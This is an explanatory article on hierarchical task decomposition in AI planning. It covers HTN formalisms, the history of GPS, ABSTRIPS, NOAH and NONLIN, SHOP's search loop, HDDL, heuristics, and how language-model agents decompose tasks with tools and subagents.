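# Hierarchical task decomposition for AI planners, from task networks to language-model agents

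## What a task decomposition consists of

Hierarchical task decomposition solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller tasks, and splitting those again, until every remaining task can be carried out directly. In artificial intelligence, the idea belongs to automated planning, the study of programs that work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. Planning researchers defined it exactly, chiefly under the name hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. Programs built on language models now also decompose tasks, usually in ordinary prose and often while the work is under way. People in the two traditions use many of the same terms, but not always with the same meaning.

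A standard delivery problem illustrates most of the terms. A package at a house in one city must reach an office in another. Trucks drive only within a city and planes fly only between airports, so the package must travel by truck, then by plane, then by truck again. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) uses this domain to introduce a planner that consults a language model, and the task names below follow that paper.

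### States, actions and goals

A state describes the world at one moment. In STRIPS, the simple formalism on which *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) builds the hierarchical ones, a state is a set of facts. Facts in the set are true, and all others count as false. For the delivery, the initial state contains `at(package, house)`, `at(truck1, house)`, `at(plane, airport1)` and `at(truck2, airport2)`, along with permanent facts about which places are in the same city.

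An action changes the state. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. If *pre*, *add* and *del* stand for these three sets, an action is executable in a state *s* when *pre* ⊆ *s*, and the state that follows is

*s*′ = (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*.

Loading the package onto the first truck requires `at(truck1, house)` and `at(package, house)`. The action deletes `at(package, house)` and adds `at(package, truck1)`. Without the deletion, the package would be listed as both at the house and on the truck.

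A goal is a condition that should become true, whatever actions bring it about, here `at(package, office)`. In classical planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal, where each action can be executed in the state left by the actions before it.

With these notions alone, a program can search for a delivery plan. In the lecture slides *HTN Representation and Planning*, Nau (2025) uses long-distance travel to explain why one might want more. A brute-force search has to consider many combinations of vehicles and routes, but people often already have some idea of how to look for a solution.

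### Tasks and methods

The basic unit of HTN planning is the task, a named activity. A primitive task is one that a single action carries out directly, such as `drive(truck1, house, airport1)`. A compound task, such as `transportPackage(package, house, office)`, has no action of its own, so a planner must replace it with smaller tasks before it can be carried out.

*HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) proposes a common input language for HTN planners in which primitive tasks have preconditions and effects, while a compound task is only a name that refers to the ways of refining it. Some other formalisms, including ChatHTN, attach preconditions and effects to compound tasks as well.

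A compound task specifies what to accomplish, and a method is a rule that gives one way to accomplish it by replacing the task with subtasks. Methods often have conditions for their use. For example, a method from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues replaces `truckTransport` with loading a truck, driving it and unloading it. This method applies if the package is at the starting point, the destination is in the same city and a truck is already beside the package. A planner's method library is the set of all methods available to it.

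A task network is a set of tasks with constraints on their order. Formally, it is a triple (*T*, ≺, α), where *T* is a set of labels, ≺ is a strict partial order on the labels, and α maps each label to a task name. The labels let a planner tell apart repeated occurrences of the same task. The order is partial because some tasks, such as deliveries to two customers, may not need to be done in a particular order.

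Applying a method takes one compound task out of the network and puts its subtasks in its place. The subtasks inherit the ordering constraints of the task that has gone. If a customer must pay before `transportPackage` begins, the payment now has to come before each of its subtasks. A solution is a network that satisfies three conditions:

- applying methods to the initial network leads to it;
- it contains only primitive tasks;
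- its actions are executable from the initial state in at least one permitted order.

A planner looks for such a network by trying methods and abandoning those that lead nowhere.

None of these conditions involves a goal. An HTN planner looks for a way to perform tasks, so its result can differ from a classical planner's even in the delivery example. Suppose the package is already at the office. The goal holds, so a classical planner returns the empty plan. An HTN planner still needs a method for the task `transportPackage(package, house, office)`. If the library offers only the truck, plane and truck route, the planner fails because there is no package at the house to load. Library writers can add methods for such trivial cases, as Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did.

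### The delivery as a tree

With one method for each compound task, the delivery decomposes as follows:

- `transportPackage` from the house to the office
  - `truckTransport` from the house to airport 1
    - load the package onto truck 1
    - drive truck 1 from the house to airport 1
    - unload the package
  - `planeTransport` from airport 1 to airport 2
    - load the package onto the plane
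    - fly the plane to airport 2
    - unload the package
  - `truckTransport` from airport 2 to the office
    - load the package onto truck 2
    - drive truck 2 from airport 2 to the office
    - unload the package

The nine leaves are primitive tasks that form the plan when read from top to bottom. Each compound task covers an unbroken stretch of the plan. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, use this property in a system that learns methods. In their version of the example, the first truck journey ends with the third action and the flight ends with the sixth, so the system can practise `planeTransport` separately, starting from the state after the third action.

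The root of this tree is an AND node, which succeeds only if all its children succeed. If the package reaches airport 2 and stays there, the delivery has failed.

An OR node succeeds if any one of its children does. Suppose truck 2 is at a depot across town when the plane lands. The method above no longer applies, since it requires a truck beside the package. A second method could first drive the truck to the airport and then continue as before. `truckTransport` now has two possible refinements, and it succeeds if either one does. Strictly speaking, a compound task is an OR node whose children are its methods, and each method is an AND node whose children are its subtasks. The finished tree above shows only AND nodes because it omits the methods the planner didn't choose.

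*Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, illustrates alternative methods with a travel example. One can travel from *x* to *y* on foot, by taxi or by plane. The taxi method requires getting a taxi, riding in it and paying the driver. The plane method includes two further travel tasks, to one airport and from the other, and each again requires a choice of method. Because methods can be recursive, a small library of them can generate trees of any depth.

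"Goal tree" is a more general term for any tree whose root is the overall task or goal and in which each node's children are the subtasks or subgoals that serve it. In the delivery example, the nodes could instead be conditions: the package is at airport 1, the package is at airport 2, and the package is at the office.

Such a tree contains two relations that are easy to confuse. `planeTransport` is part of `transportPackage`, and it must also wait for the first `truckTransport`. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system that divides research questions among several language-model agents, stores these relations as separate sets of edges. Hierarchy edges connect a task to its subtasks, and dependency edges connect siblings when one needs the result of another.

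A list with headings is not necessarily a tree. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a language model classify the planning structure that suits a given task, and the model's instructions exclude from the hierarchical category any flat sequence that only has descriptive labels for its phases. Nine actions under the headings "first leg", "flight" and "last leg" would therefore not count as hierarchical. The difference matters when an action fails. If truck 2 will not start, a planner with a tree can return to the task `truckTransport`, for which the library may hold another method, whereas a planner with only a heading has no task to refine again.

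### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text in response to text. On its own, it can describe loading a truck but cannot do it.

A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can read at one time, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory. The window holds up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, and 200,000 in some older ones. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which is one reason to decompose a task for a language model. A model handling the last truck journey, for example, has little use for a full record of the flight.

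A model acts outside its own text through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request naming an operation and its arguments, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then makes another request or stops. In the delivery, the model would request `loadTruck` with the truck, the package and the house as arguments, and a warehouse system would carry out the operation. The nearest equivalent in HTN planning is a primitive task, but the two are only loosely similar. A planner's action comes with a complete statement of its preconditions and effects, whereas a tool comes with a schema for its inputs. The model never receives the tool's code, so it has to infer the tool's effects on the world from descriptions and results.

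The harness is the program around the model that provides its tools, stores its state and selects its input. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, tools, context management and guardrails as its parts. The Claude API keeps no memory between requests, so the harness must resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn.

A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context window, that takes one subtask and returns a result. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming agent, says that the main conversation receives only this result. If a subagent handled the last truck journey, its three tool calls would stay in its own window, and the parent would receive only the report that the package had arrived. To the parent, this looks much like a compound task. But a subagent starts without the conversation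 history, so the parent must pass on which truck is waiting at the airport, or the subagent must look it up. Delegation also uses extra tokens, and Anthropic advises against it for small jobs, such as a single delivery, and for chains in which each step needs the full output of the one before.

### Two senses of "plan"

In the formal sense, a plan is a sequence of actions whose execution can be checked against a model of the world. If the first two of the nine actions are swapped, truck 1 drives off before anyone loads it. After the drive, `at(truck1, house)` is no longer in the state. Loading at the house requires that fact, so the check fails at the second step. A few lines of code can perform this check without any judgement about deliveries.

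In the everyday sense, a plan is a list of steps in ordinary language: take the package to the airport, put it on a flight, have a driver bring it to the office. A person might find this more useful than the nine actions, but it has no stated preconditions for a program to look up. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) explicitly use "plan" in this colloquial sense in *ADAPT*, a system in which a language model breaks up a task only after failing to carry it out. Their example is making lasagna: cook the pasta, prepare the sauce, layer the ingredients, bake. Their test of success is also informal, since the executor, the model that tries to carry out each step, reports whether it has completed the task or failed.

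A plan can be checked regardless of who wrote it. Xu and Muñoz-Avila have a language model write plans for small problems, then run each plan symbolically from the initial state, verify that every action's preconditions hold, and compare the final state with the task description. A plan that passes is as good as one found by a search algorithm. However, the check is only as good as its model of the world. If the state leaves out fuel, the check will approve a drive with an empty tank. Agents that browse the web or edit large programs often have no such model to check against.

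### Who writes the methods

The methods typically come from a domain expert (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025, *Learning HTN Methods*), and writing them is laborious. The library must also be complete, covering every task in every situation where a decomposition is possible, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count among the most stringent requirements of HTN planning. Their system gets a decomposition from a language model when the library has none that works. Deng and colleagues use no predefined library. A language model writes each decomposition during execution, and the system checks that it covers the parent task and that its dependencies contain no cycles.

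A planner is sound if every plan it returns is a correct solution, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Both properties are relative to the planner's methods. Suppose a faulty method replaces `transportPackage` with a single truck journey to airport 1. The resulting three actions follow from the method and are all executable, so they are a solution under the standard definition, and a sound planner may return them even though they leave the package at the airport. A compound task is only a name, so nothing in the definition requires `transportPackage` to deliver a package, and whoever writes the method has to ensure that it does. Even a complete planner finds only the deliveries that its methods can generate.

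When an expert writes the method library, people can inspect and test it before any plan is carried out. A language model, however, may write a method in the middle of a task, for a single use in a situation nobody foresaw. An assessment of any system that decomposes tasks should therefore establish who writes its methods and which guarantees depend on that.

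## How hierarchical planning began

Method libraries came fairly late in the history of planning. The first general problem solver worked from descriptions of single actions instead, and derived its subgoals from the conditions those actions required.

### Subgoals in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. An early account, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dates from December 1958. The central technique of GPS was means-ends analysis, which Sacerdoti describes in *Problem Solving Tactics* (1981), a survey of planning techniques. The program compares the current state with the goal and picks the action that would most reduce the difference. If the action's preconditions hold, the program applies it and compares again. Otherwise, it makes the preconditions a subgoal and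 runs the same procedure on that first.

In the delivery example, the difference is that the package is not at the office. Unloading it from truck 2 at the office would remove this difference, but first the package must be on the truck and the truck must be at the office. To get the package onto truck 2, someone must load it at airport 2, so the package must first get there, and so on back to the house. The program can work this out using only descriptions of the actions and a way to tell which actions reduce which differences, without a rule about deliveries.

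Often several actions reduce the same difference, and means-ends analysis provides no basis for choosing among them. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with STRIPS, the 1971 program that gave its name to the formalism of preconditions, additions and deletions. In the example, STRIPS can either make coffee or buy it ready-brewed. It starts with no money, beans or grinder, and the town has a bank, a bean store and a coffee shop, but nowhere to buy a grinder. STRIPS chooses to make coffee and plans trips to the bank and the bean store before it considers the grinder, which it cannot get. It then has to backtrack, that is, return to an earlier choice and try the alternative, and the planning for money and beans is wasted.

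### Leaving out detail

Someone who knew the town would have thought about the grinder first. In 1974, Earl Sacerdoti published ABSTRIPS, an extension of STRIPS that gets a similar result by ranking preconditions according to how hard they are to achieve.

A person supplies a rough ranking, which the program then adjusts. Preconditions that no action can make true or false, such as the existence of a shop, get the highest value. For each of the others, the program looks for a short plan that would achieve it, assuming that the preconditions ranked above it already hold. If there is such a plan, the precondition is a detail and keeps its rough rank. If there is none, it moves above all the details. In Cohen's example the values, called criticalities, come out as follows:

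| Precondition | Criticality |
|---|---|
| The bank or shop exists | 5 |
| Having a grinder | 4 |
| Having beans, boiling water or money | 2 |
| Being at a particular place | 1 |

ABSTRIPS first plans with only the level 5 conditions and treats all others as true, so making coffee looks feasible. Level 4 adds the need for a grinder, which no plan can supply. The program therefore returns to the top level before it has planned for beans or money, and switches to buying brewed coffee. Level 2 adds the need for money, and level 1 adds the need to be in the right places. The final plan is to go to the bank, get money, go to the coffee shop and buy the coffee.

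GPS had already used a simpler version of this idea to prove theorems in logic. According to Cohen, it replaced the four logical connectives with a single abstract symbol, solved the simplified problem, and mapped the solution back to the original problem.

The savings depend on the details being independent of each other. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, a later reconstruction of the algorithm, found that ABSTRIPS's method of choosing details assumes they are independent, and that ABSTRIPS can make the planner perform worse when they aren't.

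### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

ABSTRIPS produces a hierarchy of plans, but it never replaces a task with its parts. In the delivery example, suppose the planner ignores where the vehicles are and keeps only the permanent facts about which places each one can reach. Six actions are then enough: load and unload truck 1, load and unload the plane, load and unload truck 2. When the planner restores the ignored conditions, it keeps all six actions and inserts a drive, a flight and another drive between them, which gives the nine actions of the full plan.

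In HTN planning, by contrast, the finished plan contains no compound tasks. The intermediate plans also lack detail, but for a different reason. The six-action plan solves a simplified version of the problem, and a program can check that it does. A network of `truckTransport`, `planeTransport` and `truckTransport` doesn't solve any problem until methods define what those names stand for.

The two approaches also require different input from people. If truck 2 is at a depot across town, the planner that leaves out detail can add another drive to the airport, because that achieves the missing condition. The HTN planner needs a method that covers the case. But its methods can include what people already know about deliveries, whereas the other planner has to find each step by search.

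Researchers have used "hierarchical planning" for both planning with abstraction and task decomposition. Cohen applies the term to any planner that builds a plan at several levels of abstraction, including ABSTRIPS and NOAH, the program from which HTN planning descends. Knoblock (1994) reserves it for planners that solve a problem in an abstract space and then refine the solution, and gives GPS, ABSTRIPS, ABTWEAK, PABLO and PRODIGY as examples. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) lists NOAH, NONLIN, DEVISER and SIPE as planners based on task decomposition, none of which are among Knoblock's examples.

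### The Sussman anomaly

A planner that splits a problem into subgoals must still choose the order in which to achieve them. Ten subgoals have more than three million possible orders, too many to try one by one. Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented HACKER, a program that avoided this search. It treated subgoals as independent, achieved them in an arbitrary order, and repaired the plan if they interfered. The thesis also described a small problem, now called the Sussman anomaly, that this strategy handles badly.

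Three blocks are on a table. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. It can go only onto the table or onto another block with a clear top.

```
  Start          Goal

                  A
  C               B
  A   B           C
 -------         ---
```

The goal has two parts: A is on B, and B is on C.

Suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. Block C is in the way, so the planner moves C to the table and then puts A on B. The second subgoal is to put B on C, but B cannot move with A on top of it. The planner must take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal.

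Now suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting B on C. Both blocks are clear, so it can do this in one move, leaving a tower with B on C and C on A. To put A on B, it must then clear A, which requires taking B off C and undoing the subgoal it has just achieved.

HACKER reorders goals only within one level of the plan, and here both orders fail. Cohen explains that it has to let one subgoal be undone and then achieve it a second time. It puts B on C, takes B off, moves C off A, puts B back on C and finally puts A on B. These are five moves, and three are enough:

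1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

The first and third moves serve the subgoal of having A on B, and the second serves the other subgoal. In the delivery example, the steps of each compound task were consecutive. Here, the second move has to come between the two moves that put A on B, so a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find the three-move plan.

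Other planners of the 1970s solved the problem by repairing or rearranging a sequence. Austin Tate's INTERPLAN could move a step between levels. After both orders of the subgoals had failed, it moved the step of clearing A from the first subgoal to a position ahead of both. Richard Waldinger's planner added one step at a time and, when a step did harm at the end of the plan, tried it earlier. Both methods work on three blocks. But INTERPLAN had to achieve the affected goals again after each reordering, which Cohen considers very inefficient when many goals interact. Waldinger's planner had no guidance on where to insert a step.

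### NOAH

NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies) left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. Sacerdoti's *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975) describes its underlying data structure, the procedural net, which represents a plan as a partial ordering of actions. Sacerdoti's longer report, *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975), presents the programs built on the procedural net.

A procedural net has several levels, each a more detailed version of the whole plan than the one before. To produce the next level, NOAH runs functions that expand a step into smaller steps. People write these functions, forerunners of HTN methods, for each domain. One of Cohen's examples expands "make coffee" into boiling water, grinding coffee, putting the coffee in a filter and pouring the water through. Once NOAH has expanded a level, programs called critics check it for conflicts and waste, using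 a table of every fact that more than one step at that level makes true or false.

For the three blocks, NOAH begins with a single step, "achieve A on B and B on C", and expands it into two steps with no order between them. The next level has two parallel branches:

- clear A and clear B, then put A on B;
- clear B and clear C, then put B on C.

One critic detects steps that destroy a precondition of a step in a parallel branch. Putting A on B leaves B covered, but B must be clear before the second branch can move it. The critic therefore places "put A on B" after "put B on C". Another critic removes one copy of "clear B", which appears twice.

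Blocks B and C are clear from the start, so only "clear A" needs further work. It expands into clearing C and putting C somewhere else, with a placeholder for the location. This creates another conflict, because putting B on C would cover C, which must be clear to move off A. C must therefore move first. The resulting three-move plan is to move C away, put B on C and put A on B. NOAH found it without undoing any ordering decision, because it had ordered steps only when it had a reason to.

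NOAH was part of SRI's Computer-based Consultant project. Tate (1976) describes the consultant as a system to guide an apprentice mechanical engineer through workbench jobs, such as assembling an air compressor. The levels of the net were useful for instruction as well as search. The system could tell a trained engineer to bolt the mounting bracket to the frame, and give a novice the smaller steps. If something unexpected happened, NOAH could patch the net and continue.

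### NONLIN and the choices NOAH could not undo

NOAH still had to make choices, and it could not go back if one was wrong. When it found a conflict, it corrected it in one way and kept no record of the alternatives. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, pointed out that this made some simple block-moving problems impossible for NOAH to solve. NOAH also kept no record of the alternatives when it chose among several expansions of a step or decided to merge two steps.

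Tate's planner, NONLIN, kept the alternatives at each such point. To resolve ordering conflicts, it also recorded why each condition was needed. In a house-building plan, for example, the scaffolding might go up at step 4 because step 6 needs it. The condition "scaffolding erected" then has a range from step 4 to step 6. If laying the drive requires the scaffolding to be down, that job must fall entirely before or after the range. NONLIN could try one order and return to the other if the first failed.

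NONLIN also uses the ranges to identify conflicts it can ignore. An action may have many effects that no later step depends on, and NOAH could not separate these from the important ones. When it added an action to achieve a goal, it protected all the action's effects up to that goal's place in the plan, so it could fail to find an order when one existed. NONLIN protects an effect only if a later step needs it.

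Tate also criticized NOAH's test for whether a fact holds at a given step. In a fixed sequence, a program can look back to the last action that affected the fact. But in a partially ordered plan, another action that might run in parallel could change it, and NOAH's test did not account for all such actions. NONLIN's test does, and when the answer depends on an order not yet chosen, it can find ordering constraints that would make the fact true.

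Tate reported that backtracking to fix an early mistake could require a long search, because many later ordering choices might depend on it. His colleague Lesley Daniel was developing a "decision graph" to limit how much of the plan had to change.

The input language for NONLIN, called the Task Formalism, let different people describe their own parts of a project. Each description distinguished three kinds of condition. The first kind is someone else's responsibility. A carpet fitter needs finished floorboards, but someone else lays them, so the planner should not add steps for laying them. The second kind is the fitter's own responsibility, such as getting the carpet to the site, and the planner may add steps for it. The third kind only determines whether a description applies. For example, moving whatever is on top of a block is a way to clear it only if something is on top. If the planner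 treated that condition as a goal, it might put a block there just to take it off again.

Tate wanted NONLIN to produce the networks of jobs that project managers use for scheduling. Operations research had good techniques for finding the critical path through such a network, but people still drew up the network by hand. The Edinburgh project was studying house building and the maintenance of power station generators.

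### Programs without a theory

By 1983, Tate had traced all work on planners of this type back to NOAH in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*. A timeline of the field by Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) shows two predecessors to NOAH, ABSTRIPS and HACKER.

At SRI, David Wilkins built SIPE, which made plans and monitored their execution. He described the monitoring in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (1984) and later developed the system into SIPE-2. Tate's group in Edinburgh followed NONLIN with O-Plan. Researchers applied SIPE to mission planning for aircraft carriers, and DEVISER, another planner in this line, to sequencing activities on the Voyager spacecraft.

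Theory lagged well behind practice. Erol, Hendler and Nau observed in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994) that most practical work of the previous fifteen years had used task decomposition, yet almost all the analysis concerned STRIPS-style planners. The basic procedure was to expand a task, let critics find conflicts, apply one of their suggestions and repeat, but nobody had published a clear version with a proof that it was sound and complete. Two papers from the early 1990s had begun to formalise the notation but had not settled what the expressions meant.

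Tate found the gaps in NOAH by examining it and comparing it with another program. Without an agreed definition of a correct solution, no one could prove that NONLIN's repairs were enough, or tell whether a failure came from the planner or from the task descriptions it was given.

The purpose of decomposition also remained in doubt. Researchers had brought partial ordering into STRIPS-style planning and defined it exactly, but they had not done the same for compound tasks. Erol and colleagues complained that people dismissed compound tasks as mere tricks for efficiency. On that view, a method only helps a planner reach a goal faster, and a planner with enough time could do without it. Erol and colleagues thought that task networks could express problems that STRIPS-style goals could not. To prove this, they needed a formal definition of what it means for a plan to accomplish a task. They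 published one in 1994, together with UMCP, a planning algorithm that they proved sound and complete.

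## How a task network planner finds a plan

Erol, Hendler and Nau's 1994 definition allowed elaborate constraints inside a task network. Höller and colleagues note in their HDDL paper that recent planners mostly use simpler formalisms, such as the one Geier and Bercher introduced in 2011.

### The formal definition

An HTN planning problem consists of a set of facts, a set *A* of actions, a set *C* of compound tasks, a set *M* of methods, an initial state *s*₀ and an initial task network *tn*₀. A task network is the triple (*T*, ≺, α) of labels, order and labelling defined in the first section. A method is a pair (*c*, *tn*), where *c* is a compound task and *tn* is a network that may replace it.

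Suppose the label *t* stands for the compound task *c* in the network (*T*, ≺, α), and a method for *c* has the network (*T*ₘ, ≺ₘ, αₘ), whose labels are all new. Applying the method gives a network (*T*′, ≺′, α′) in which

- *T*′ = (*T* \ {*t*}) ∪ *T*ₘ;
- α′ agrees with αₘ on the new labels and with α on the old ones;
- ≺′ contains ≺ₘ and every pair in ≺ that does not involve *t*. If *a* ≺ *t*, then *a* also precedes every new label, and if *t* ≺ *b*, every new label precedes *b*.

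After its first decomposition, the delivery has label 1 for the truck journey to the airport, 2 for the flight and 3 for the last truck journey. Refining the flight removes label 2 and adds 4, 5 and 6 for loading, flying and unloading. The new labels all come after label 1 and before label 3. A method may also have no subtasks, in which case applying it just removes the task.

The notation *tn*₀ →* *tn* means that zero or more method applications lead from *tn*₀ to *tn*. The three conditions on a solution *tn* = (*T*, ≺, α) are then: *tn*₀ →* *tn*; α(*t*) ∈ *A* for every label *t*; and some order that respects ≺ is executable from *s*₀. Because →* allows only method applications, a planner cannot add a useful action that no method contains.

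A problem may also include a goal that must hold at the end. Such a goal would expose the faulty method from the first section, which left the package at the airport. Including a goal is convenient but adds no expressive power, because a library writer can get the same result with a final task that has the goal as its precondition and no effects.

### Progression and plan-space search

Progression search plans tasks in the order they will be executed. The planner keeps a current state and a network of remaining tasks, and it works only on a task that no other remaining task precedes. If the task is primitive, the planner applies it to the state and removes it from the network. If it is compound, the planner replaces it using a method. When no tasks remain, the applied actions form the plan. The best-known early planner of this type is SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner), which Nau,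 Cao, Lotem and Muñoz-Avila presented in 1999.

In plan-space search, each node is a partial plan, which the planner refines until it becomes a solution. The planner can refine any task in the network, whether the task comes early or late in the plan. UMCP worked this way, and so did the first solvers in PANDA, a family of HTN planners that began at Ulm University.

According to *HTN Planning as Heuristic Progression Search* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020), plan-space search represents its options more compactly than progression search because it can leave tasks unordered. Two unrelated deliveries of nine actions each can be interleaved in 48,620 ways, and one partial plan can represent them all. But a plan-space planner has only limited information about the current state. It may have to choose a method for the last truck journey before it has determined where the trucks will be.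 A progression planner has already applied every earlier action, so its current state includes the trucks' locations.

### SHOP's loop

SHOP keeps its tasks in a fixed order, which makes the procedure short. Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva (2022), in *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations*, give a version of it that amounts to the following:

```
function PLAN(state, tasks)
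    if tasks is empty: return the empty plan
    t = the first task;  rest = the other tasks

    if t is primitive:
        if the preconditions of t hold in state:
            p = PLAN(state after t, rest)
            if p is not FAILURE: return t followed by p

    if t is compound:
        for each method m for t, and each choice of objects for
                its variables that makes its conditions true in state:
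            p = PLAN(state, subtasks of m followed by rest)
            if p is not FAILURE: return p

    return FAILURE
```

To see the planner backtrack, suppose the first city also has a small airfield with no plane. The method for `transportPackage` has a variable for the departure airport, which only has to be in the same city as the package. The planner tries the airfield first. Every other task has a single method.

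1. The only task is `transportPackage`. With the airfield as the departure point, the method replaces it with a truck journey to the airfield, a flight from there to airport 2 and a truck journey to the office.
2. The first task is now `truckTransport` to the airfield. Truck 1 is beside the package, so the planner puts loading, driving and unloading at the front of the list.
3. All three actions are executable. The package is now at the airfield.
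4. The next task is `planeTransport` from the airfield. Its method requires a plane beside the package, but the plane is at airport 1. No method applies, and the call returns FAILURE.
5. The failure passes back through unloading, driving and loading, which have no alternatives, and through `truckTransport`, for which there is no other truck. It reaches the call for `transportPackage`, which still holds the initial state, and the planner tries airport 1 instead.
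6. This time every condition holds, and the function returns the nine actions of the original plan.

Little work is wasted here, but the waste can grow quickly because the loop always returns to its most recent choice. With five trucks at the house, it would try sending each one to the airfield before reconsidering the choice of airport.

Recursion can cause worse trouble. The example domain in the HDDL paper includes the task `get-to`. One method for this task is to get to an intermediate place first and then drive on from there. Applying this method puts another `get-to` at the front of the list without changing the state. If the planner keeps trying this method first, it never reaches an action.

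### Conditions on methods, and HDDL

A library writer can keep the planner from considering the detour to the airfield by requiring, in the method for `transportPackage`, that a plane be at the departure airport. SHOP also lets the writer arrange the methods for a task as an if-else chain, in which a method is available only if the conditions of all earlier methods fail. For `get-to`, the chain could start with "already there", continue with "there is a direct road" and only then allow an intermediate stop.

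HDDL, the common input language from the first section, keeps method conditions but leaves out the if-else chains. Höller and colleagues argue that a chain of this kind is advice to a depth-first planner and not part of the "physics of the domain", so it has no place in a description meant for all planners. They have doubts about method conditions too, since people mostly use them to guide the search, but kept them because they are so common. The truck method looks like this in HDDL:

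```
(:method m-truck
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?from ?to - location)
  :task (truckTransport ?p ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?from) (at ?t ?from)
                     (same-city ?from ?to))
  :ordered-subtasks (and (load ?p ?t ?from)
                         (drive ?t ?from ?to)
                         (unload ?p ?t ?to)))
```

Method conditions cause another problem when tasks are only partially ordered. Planners usually turn the conditions into an extra primitive task that has no effects and comes before the method's other subtasks. This task comes immediately before them in a totally ordered problem, but other tasks can come in between if the order is partial. Suppose a method allows a hired truck only if the company's own truck is out. After the check passes, a second delivery could bring the company truck back, and the plan could still include loading the hired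 truck. The standard semantics allows this because it requires only that the condition held at some earlier point.

Before HDDL, planners used different input languages, which made the planners hard to compare and models hard to reuse. Some languages also made errors hard to find. In SHOP's language, for example, any task that is not defined as an action counts as compound, so a domain is still valid if the writer forgets to define an action. HDDL requires writers to declare every compound task. It does not cover time, but *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposes an extension for actions with durations.

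### What a heuristic estimates

A search heuristic estimates how far a point in the search is from a solution, usually as a number of actions or a total cost, so that the planner can try the most promising option first. SHOP's loop has no such estimate and tries methods in the order it finds them. An HTN heuristic has to account for the remaining tasks as well as the state, because the plan must contain whatever actions the methods require.

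A planner can estimate costs from the task decomposition graph, which links each compound task to its methods and each method to its subtasks. A simple estimate adds up the costs of each method's subtasks and gives each compound task the cost of its lowest-cost method. If each action costs 1, a truck journey costs 3 and the whole delivery costs 9. If a second method first fetches the truck, that method costs 4, but the estimate for the journey stays at 3 even when the truck is at the depot, because the graph doesn't include the current state. Planners that look for the lowest-cost plan depend on admissible estimates, which never exceed the true cost. PANDA's plan-space solver uses admissible estimates from such a graph.

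Höller, Bercher and colleagues proposed combining heuristics with progression search so that the heuristics could use the current state. All earlier HTN planners with heuristics had searched plan space. Their relaxed composition heuristics translate the problem into a simplified classical one that builds the decomposition tree from the leaves up. Performing an action marks its task as done. Each method becomes an extra action that requires its subtasks to be done and then marks the compound task as done. The goal is to have all the remaining tasks done. The simplified problem ignores some of the hierarchy's constraints, so it has more solutions than the real one. Any heuristic from classical planning can estimate the distance to its goal. In the airfield example, nothing in the library brings a plane to the airfield, so the flight from there can never be marked as done. A planner using this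 estimate can drop the branch before adding any truck-loading action to the plan.

A landmark is something that every solution must include, such as the flight to airport 2. Counting the landmarks still missing gives another estimate. In *The PANDADealer System for Totally Ordered HTN Planning in the 2023 IPC*, Olz, Höller and Bercher describe a planner that can keep two queues of search nodes, one sorted by a relaxed composition heuristic and the other by landmarks, and take nodes from each in turn.

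PANDADealer also looks ahead through the whole list of remaining tasks. Before the search, it works out approximate preconditions and effects for each method from the actions the method can lead to. During the search, it steps through the list with an optimistic state, adding every fact that a task might make true and deleting only those that the task is certain to make false. If a task further down the list has no applicable method even in this state, the branch is a dead end. If the task has exactly one, the planner applies that method immediately, because any plan on this branch would have to use it.

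### Handing the problem to another solver

Researchers have worked far more on search for classical planning than for HTN planning, so some HTN planners translate their problems into classical ones. In *Making Translations to Classical Planning Competitive with Other HTN Planners*, Behnke, Pollitt and colleagues (2022) store the list of remaining tasks as a stack inside the classical state. An action is executable only if it is at the top of the stack, and executing it removes it. Each method becomes an action that replaces a compound task at the top of the stack with the method's subtasks. The goal is an empty stack.

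The stack needs a fixed size, because a classical state is finite while recursive methods can make a task list grow without limit. HTN planning is undecidable in general, so no size is enough for every problem. The planner starts with a small stack and enlarges it if it finds no plan. The delivery needs five positions, because once the planner has refined the first truck journey, the stack holds three actions as well as the flight and the last truck journey. If intermediate tasks split every method into steps of at most two subtasks, three positions are enough.

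Behnke and colleagues found that this splitting reduced the required stack size to an average of 43% of the original. They also merged each method with any actions at its start, so that the planner no longer puts an action on the stack only to remove it in the next step. Together, the two changes raised the number of problems solved from 537 to 712 out of 892.

*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) lists encoding the problem in propositional logic as the other main form of translation. Here the planner typically limits the depth of decomposition, represents the possible choices of methods and actions as true-or-false variables, and gives the resulting formula to a general satisfiability (SAT) solver. If the formula has no solution, the planner increases the depth and tries again.

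### The planning competitions

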